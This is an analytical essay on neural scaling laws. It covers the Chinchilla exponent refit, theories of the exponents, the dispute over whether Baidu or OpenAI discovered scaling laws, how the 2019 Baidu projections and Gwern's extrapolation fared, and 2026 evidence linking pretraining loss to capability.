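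Chinchilla's exponent is less certain than it first appeared. Hoffmann and colleagues' third method gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent relating model size to compute, which excludes the 0.49 and 0.50 from their other two methods. A model with a trillion parameters would need 21 trillion training tokens according to the first method and 94 trillion according to the third. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, partly reconstructed the data, challenged the confidence intervals and refitted the formula. Their new fit is consistent with the first two methods, and the original team acknowledged the error.

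The refit moved the floor from 1.69 to 1.82 and the data exponent from -0.28 to -0.37. Yet between a billion and a hundred billion tokens, the new curve falls from 2.88 to 2.02, a slope of -0.078, almost the same as before. This visible slope is easy to measure, but the fitted exponent depends on the assumed floor, which nobody has reached. The recommended split is more stable. Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* that it barely changed under different ways of counting Chinchilla's parameters.

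### Do better designs change the slope?

Hestness et al. claimed that, on a log-log plot of error against data, better architectures lower the line but don't change its slope. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found some support for this. When they varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40, the loss changed by only a few percent. Models trained on web pages also improved with size at nearly the same rate on books and Wikipedia as on web pages. But the comparison with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that Hestness et al. had used, did not support the claim. LSTMs did as well as Transformers on words near the start of a passage but fell behind on later ones.

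Thompson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the claim much more directly. An earlier estimate held that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they removed important innovations one at a time from small models, they could account for less than a factor of 10, and other innovations in the literature added less than another factor of 10. They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at several scales and found that the two have different scaling exponents with respect to compute. They found little difference in scaling for many other innovations.

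A better exponent matters more than a lower line with the same slope because its advantage grows with scale. In an invented example, loss falls with computation C as C^-0.05 for one design and C^-0.04 for another, and both start at the same loss. After a 10,000-fold increase in computation, the second design needs ten times as much computation to match the first. After another 10,000-fold increase, it needs a hundred times as much.

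Hestness and colleagues seem to have been right about most design changes but wrong about the most important one of the period. Their comparisons were all between recurrent networks, so they could not have revealed this exception. Strictly, their claim was about data, whereas the newer result is about computation. The newer result also weakens their advice to look for designs on small data sets, because small tests undervalue designs whose advantage grows with scale.

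### Where the exponents might come from

Hestness and colleagues could not explain their exponents, and Kaplan and colleagues called the scaling with model size and computation "especially mysterious". Sharma and Kaplan proposed an explanation later in 2020, in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*. They supposed that real data varies in only d independent ways, and that a network with N parameters divides this d-dimensional space into about N patches, each about N^(-1/d) wide. Within each patch, the network approximates a smooth function with a linear one. The error of this approximation is proportional to the square of the patch's width, so the squared error falls as N^(-4/d). With 50 dimensions the exponent is -0.08, and simpler data, which has fewer dimensions, gives a steeper curve.

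Marcus Hutter's *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) models a learner that memorizes items, without using geometry. The learner makes mistakes only on items it hasn't seen. If a few items are common and a great many are rare, it always has more to learn. When an item's frequency is proportional to its rank to the power -(1 + a), the error after n examples falls as n to the power -a/(1 + a). The exponent is -0.5 for a = 1 and -0.09 for a = 0.1, so the same mechanism can produce both the textbook exponent and the one Baidu measured.

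Both theories attribute the slope to the data, as does *Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws* (2025), which derives the exponent from the data's redundancy. This fits Baidu's finding that the slope varies by field and hardly at all by model design. The difference between LSTMs and Transformers is hard to explain under any of the three, because both were trained on the same data. A Meta study, *On the Origin of Neural Scaling Laws*, found a further difficulty for explanations like Hutter's. Transformers trained on random walks through random graphs produced power laws even when the data had no power-law structure.

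Others doubt that a single power law is the right shape. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, by Caballero and colleagues (2022), joins several power-law segments with smooth bends, which suits curves that change slope partway. The added flexibility improves the fit but doesn't help much with forecasting, since data from before a bend may show no sign of it. No theory so far gives a company its exponent without measurement, which was also true when the Baidu team published in 2017.

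### Who discovered scaling laws?

In late 2024 people in AI began to argue again about whether Baidu had found scaling laws before OpenAI. *Did China’s Baidu discover scaling laws before OpenAI?*, a news report reposted by Sensi Tech Hub, traces the renewed argument to Amodei's recollection of his speech work at Baidu in 2014. The question also concerned national standing, since most accounts treat the United States as the leader in large models. In the same month Booth (2024) wrote in TIME that Baidu had demonstrated predictable gains in 2017 and that OpenAI, "noticing the same trend", coined the term "scaling laws" in 2020.

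The first argument for crediting Baidu is that its paper appeared 25 months before OpenAI's. It also covered four fields instead of one and already proposed using the curves to plan data and hardware. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged it as close to their own work. Amodei, the last author of the OpenAI paper, had also worked with Baidu's Diamos on *Deep Speech 2*.

OpenAI's supporters can answer that the Baidu team never fitted error against computation, although Booth's summary suggests that it did. OpenAI's law for computation, which spanned eight orders of magnitude, turned an observed regularity into a guide for spending money, and this kind of law is what most people now mean by a scaling law. The OpenAI team also varied model size over six orders of magnitude, whereas the Baidu team had mainly recorded which size performed best.

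Neither Baidu nor OpenAI was first to make the narrower claim that error falls as a power law in data. Cortes and colleagues at Bell Laboratories had fitted and extrapolated such a curve in the early 1990s, and the Meta study lists them ahead of both companies. Baidu has the best claim to showing that the pattern holds across deep learning, and OpenAI to the law for computation. Rosenfeld and colleagues, who are rarely mentioned in the dispute, produced the formula that combines data, model size and an error floor.

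## Forecasts drawn from the curves, 2019 to 2026

Three members of the Baidu team used the curves to make numerical forecasts that could be checked later. In *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019) calculated how much data, how many parameters and how much computing time each field would need to reach an accuracy that experts wanted. They wrote for chip designers, who need to know what kind of model their hardware will have to train.

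### The 2019 projection

The best word model at the time had a loss of 3.37 nats per word, and the target was 2.48, or 74% of that. At a data exponent of -0.066, reaching the target takes about 100 times the data. The number of parameters grows as the data to the power of 0.68, so the model has to be 23 times larger. With computation per example roughly proportional to the number of parameters, one pass through the data would take about 84 years on a single accelerator (a chip for training neural networks) similar to Nvidia's V100.

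| Task | Best error then | Target | Data needed | Parameters needed | One pass on one accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word models | 3.37 nats per word | 2.48 | 100 times (77 billion words) | 23 times (23.8 billion) | 84 years |
| Character models | 1.30 bits per character | 0.70 | 971 times (3.4 trillion characters) | 456 times (146 billion) | 9,600 years |
| Translation | 28% of word pieces | 12% | 750 times (97 billion word pieces) | 90 times (18.9 billion) | 44 years |
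| Speech | 9.5% of characters | 4% | 33 times (14 billion characters) | 6.6 times (727 million) | 93 days |
| Images | 19.4% of first guesses | 5% | 81 times (103 million images) | 12 times (732 million) | 84 days |

The speech row in the table does not match the printed exponent. With an exponent of -0.291, cutting the error from 9.5% to 4% takes about 20 times the data, rather than the 33 times in the table. For characters, the printed exponent of -0.092 gives about 840 times the data, while -0.09 gives the table's figure of 971. This difference of 0.002 in the exponent changes the estimate by more than 130 times the original dataset.

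The choice of targets is a bigger problem. The word and character targets are close to estimated lower bounds on the entropy of English, which is the irreducible error, or floor, for a language model's loss. Hestness and colleagues used a power law with no floor to project the loss down to about where the floor should be. If the floor for word models is 2.2 nats, a curve with that floor and the same slope at 3.37 nats would need about 1,850 times the data to reach the target of 2.48, instead of 100 times.

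They did not conclude from the 84-year estimate that the target was out of reach. Using a known LSTM variant and a larger vocabulary cut the estimate by a factor of 11.7. Modeling memory traffic more realistically raised it to about 4,700 days, and spreading the work over 2,048 accelerators brought one pass through the data down to about a week. They advised chip makers to focus more on recurrent networks and to give accelerators much more memory.

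### How the projection fared

Character models allow the best comparison because language models of about the projected size appeared soon afterwards. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, eight months after the projection. Newer models read tokens instead of characters, so the figures below assume four characters per token, a common rule of thumb for English. The GPT-3 entry uses a loss of 1.73 nats per token, an estimate from *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay by the pseudonymous AI writer Gwern Branwen. The Chinchilla entry uses 1.94 nats per token, calculated from Chinchilla's own fitted formula.

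| | Parameters | Characters of training text | Bits per character | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 projection | 146 billion | 3.4 trillion | 0.70 | about 44,000 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | about 1.2 trillion | about 0.62 | 3,640 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | about 5.6 trillion | about 0.70 | about 6,700 |

The projected model size and amount of text were both within a factor of three of what these two models used. The projected computation was too high by a factor of 7 to 12, partly because a character model takes one step per character and a token model takes one step for every four characters.

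Some of this agreement is probably luck. The projection was for the Billion Word Dataset, whose sentences are in random order, so a model gets no help from earlier sentences. Web pages keep their order and are easier to predict. The projection also assumed a recurrent network. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* summarizes experiments in which an LSTM needed about 6 times the computation of a Transformer at 10^15 operations, 28 times at 10^17, and an extrapolated 91 times at the scale of the first Transformer. A recurrent network of the projected size would probably have done worse than 0.70 bits on the same web text. It seems fair to credit the forecast with the right order of magnitude for model size and data, and to leave its error prediction unscored.

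Nobody can judge the forecast for word models either. The target of 2.48 nats corresponds to a perplexity of 12, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely words. Gwern also gives 12 as a "highly extrapolated" estimate of human performance on the Billion Word Dataset. GPT-2, which had not trained on that dataset, scored 43. OpenAI then dropped the test for GPT-3 because much of it was in the training data.

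The image forecast did not hold, at least as written. By 2022 the best published classifiers still got about 9% of their first guesses wrong on ImageNet, although they had trained on billions of pictures rather than the forecast's 103 million. But mistakes in ImageNet's labels had become part of the problem, because below some error rate a classifier can improve its score only by reproducing them. Gwern notes that by 2020 BiT, a Google classifier, predicted ImageNet's corrected labels better than the original ones. The forecast's target also looks doubtful. A well-known estimate puts human error on ImageNet at about 5%, but it allows five guesses per picture, and Hestness and colleagues may have applied it to the first guess alone.

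In speech, the projected 33-fold increase would raise the 2017 study's 11,940 hours of data to about 390,000, while the printed exponent gives 230,000. OpenAI trained its speech recognizer Whisper, released in 2022, on 680,000 hours, including 438,000 hours of English recordings with English transcripts. The amounts are similar, but the error rates are hard to compare because researchers usually score Whisper by its word errors on public test sets, while Baidu's target was a character error rate on its own recordings. Translation results are also hard to compare with the forecast, since researchers seldom report the share of wrong word pieces.

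### Gwern's extrapolation to human-level prediction

None of these projections includes a date by which a machine will be able to do a person's job. Gwern's essay, written just after GPT-3, comes much closer to giving one. The essay takes its numbers from OpenAI's curves and mentions the Baidu study once, as "the early scaling paper", in a passage about Chinese companies.

Gwern argues that predicting text well enough eventually requires understanding what the text is about. A model first learns which letters are common, then words, then which words occur together, and each of these lowers the loss a great deal. What is left to learn comes up rarely and is harder. Always picking the right pronoun for "Janelle", instead of guessing "he" or "she" at random, lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character, but any reader would notice a wrong pronoun. People predict English at about 0.7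 bits per character, so a model at that level would have to get nearly all such cases right, including those that depend on logic or people's motives.

Gwern also cautions that learning such rare distinctions might take more text than exists, or that a network might use all its capacity to memorize facts. Gwern explains what a very low loss would imply but doesn't settle whether anyone can reach it.

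In a long footnote to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern estimates the cost of training a model to predict text as well as a person. From scattered test results, Gwern guesses that GPT-3's loss is about twice a person's, which puts the human level at 0.86 nats per token. OpenAI's curve for GPT-3 has loss falling as computation to the power of -0.048, so halving the loss takes about 2.2 million times GPT-3's computation. If the computation in the largest training runs kept doubling every 3.4 months, as OpenAI had estimated, a run would reach the human level in 2027. If budgets stayed modest and progress came only from cheaper computation, the cost of such a run would fall from about $10 trillion in 2020 to about $1 billion in 2038. Gwern calls the extrapolation irresponsible.

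The result depends heavily on the guess about the human level of loss. If GPT-3's loss was 1.5 times that level, the same curve gives about 4,700 times GPT-3's computation, and if it was 2.5 times, about 200 million. The bits per character in the table above suggest another answer, since GPT-3 was already below 0.7 by that measure. Gwern's endpoint is also about 800,000 times the computation at which Kaplan and colleagues expected their laws to break down. With Chinchilla's floor of 1.69 nats, no amount of computation would reach 0.86, though that floor was estimated on different text.

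Gwern also mixes units when he writes that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73. The first number is in bits and the second is in nats. GPT-2's loss was 2.3 in nats, so the loss fell by only a quarter. If anything, this strengthens Gwern's case, because the new abilities that impressed him came with a smaller fall in loss than he stated.

GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, an ability that forecasts from the curves had not included. Gwern asks whether anyone had predicted quantitatively that this would happen at that scale, and answers, "Not that I know of." He gives the same answer about future models.

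By 2024 Gwern rated the Baidu study much more highly. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Gwern*, he said it "should have been the most important paper of the year" and faulted AI commentators for not knowing it. He also said it showed scaling laws continuing practically forever, but the Baidu team measured a far smaller range and expected the curves to flatten.

The paper also plays no role in his account of how he changed his mind. He had read Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who extrapolated the growth of computing power to the level of the human brain. He also followed Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who updated their numbers and expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030. GPT-3 was the test that convinced him. In the interview, he recommends using 2028 for personal planning, a date he attributes to Anthropic.

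In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written in 2022, Gwern reported that "the curves have not bent" and made predictions for the next two years. He forecast that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. ChatGPT proved this wrong within months, and he later marked it as his most important mistake. Learning curves could not have helped with this forecast because it concerned how companies would behave.

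### From a loss curve to a date

Predicting a date from a scaling curve requires several other estimates, and the 2017 paper helps with few of them.

| Step | What the forecaster has to know | What the 2017 paper offers |
|---|---|---|
| From scale to loss | How loss falls as data, models and computation grow | Fitted curves for data and model size, within the measured range |
| From years to scale | Future budgets, chip prices and supplies of data | Nothing |
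| Better methods | How quickly the computation needed for a given loss shrinks | A few comparisons of recurrent networks, but no rate |
| From loss to ability | What a model with a given loss can do | Nothing for language models |

Speech recognition is a partial exception to the last row, because its error rate is close to what users care about. A forecast of the error rate is therefore also a forecast of how well the product will work. Knowing that a language model has a loss of 2.48 nats is little help in judging whether it can write software.

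The second step caused some of the largest errors. Between about 2018 and 2021, some people used the 3.4-month doubling to argue for long timelines. They reasoned that at that rate a single training run would cost about a trillion dollars by 2025, which nobody would pay, so progress would soon stall unless AGI came first. The computation in large training runs was doubling only about every 6 to 10 months. Gwern counted 22 doublings to human-level prediction, which would take 11 to 18 years at this slower pace and move his date from 2027 to somewhere between 2031 and 2038. The public evidence of the time was also consistent with long timelines, because a curve of loss against scale does not show who will pay for the scale. This counts against the claim, which some people now make, that the scaling laws of 2017, or at least those of 2020, let anyone who was paying attention see what was coming.

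Thompson and colleagues had also treated the cost of scaling as a limit in a 2020 paper. They used results reported in many unrelated papers to infer how performance depends on computation. Gwern objected that such a collection can't replace controlled experiments, and that their curves barely predicted anything and seemed to overestimate the costs badly. The criticism of the method is sound, but the concern about cost doesn't depend on that method. Baidu's controlled experiments led to an estimate of 9,600 years on one accelerator for a single pass. Whether that much computation is prohibitive depends on how many accelerators someone is prepared to buy, and on whether better methods reduce the computation needed first.

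### What a given loss was worth

For years outsiders could not check how loss related to ability in frontier models, because companies kept their models' losses secret. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a series of these losses. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that progress in predicting text is the key to understanding progress in AI, and that companies should use this measure in shared safety standards.

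The series gives the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. A forecast that extended the earlier trend would have been badly wrong about 2026. This doesn't contradict the Baidu result, which relates loss to the amount of data and not to time, but it shows that a smooth curve in data guarantees little about how fast loss will fall from year to year.

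Pachocki also links losses to abilities. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), he puts GPT-4's loss at about 0.91, says that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. An unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 by November. Getting from there to 0.70 would take about two and a half months at the 2026 pace and almost a year and a half at the old one. The forecast can be checked only loosely because it doesn't name the abilities. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as remarking that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Gwern had made much the same complaint six years earlier.

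Even in hindsight, loss is only loosely linked to ability. Pretraining loss does not measure the effects of the reinforcement learning that follows, in which a model practices tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese news site 机器之心, gives some examples, using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss on OpenAI's code | Ability index |
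|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores lower than o1 or o3. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had the same loss, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Mowshowitz sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training. Even perfect forecasts of pretraining loss would therefore not have predicted most of that progress.

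### Scale, design and the 2026 evidence

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a December 2026 essay by Jared Kaplan, tests the Baidu team's contrast between unreliable inspiration and predictable scale. Kaplan (2026), first author of OpenAI's 2020 scaling study and now Anthropic's chief science officer, still recommends loss for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he also writes, as 机器之心 reports, that algorithmic progress has been the main source of capability growth in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

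That is at most about 320 times GPT-3's computation, compared with the 2.2 million times in Gwern's footnote. The two figures measure different things, since Gwern was estimating the computation needed to predict text as well as a person. Still, models that were proving famous theorems by late 2026 had needed far less computation than one would have predicted from a curve for fixed methods.

So the part of progress that the Baidu team considered predictable did not contribute the most. But "algorithmic progress" covers more than network design. Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress* defines software progress as a reduction in the computation needed for a given capability, which includes better filtering of training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the effects of data and models by training small models on every combination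 of model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times more efficient.

The Baidu curves don't account for gains from better data. They relate error to the number of training examples, and they hold only if a larger training set contains the same kind of material as a smaller one. A company that replaces its text with better text moves to a different curve, which can't be predicted from the old exponent.

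Patel and Han's split may not hold for large models. Their biggest runs used 10^19 operations, and Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many innovations help little or even hurt in small runs and help only in large ones. Patel and Han think better designs contributed mainly by making very large runs possible, because they kept training stable and fit the work into the available memory. If so, the straight lines of 2017 continued partly because people kept inventing ways to make larger runs work, much as Baidu's largest models had needed retuning to stay near the line.

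Design is also less separate from computation than the 2017 contrast suggests. Kaplan still considers computation perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. Gwern argued similarly in 2024 that most good ideas come from trial and error, and that researchers with too little computing power give up after one failed attempt. Inspiration may be unreliable, but a company with enough computation can test many ideas and keep the few that work.
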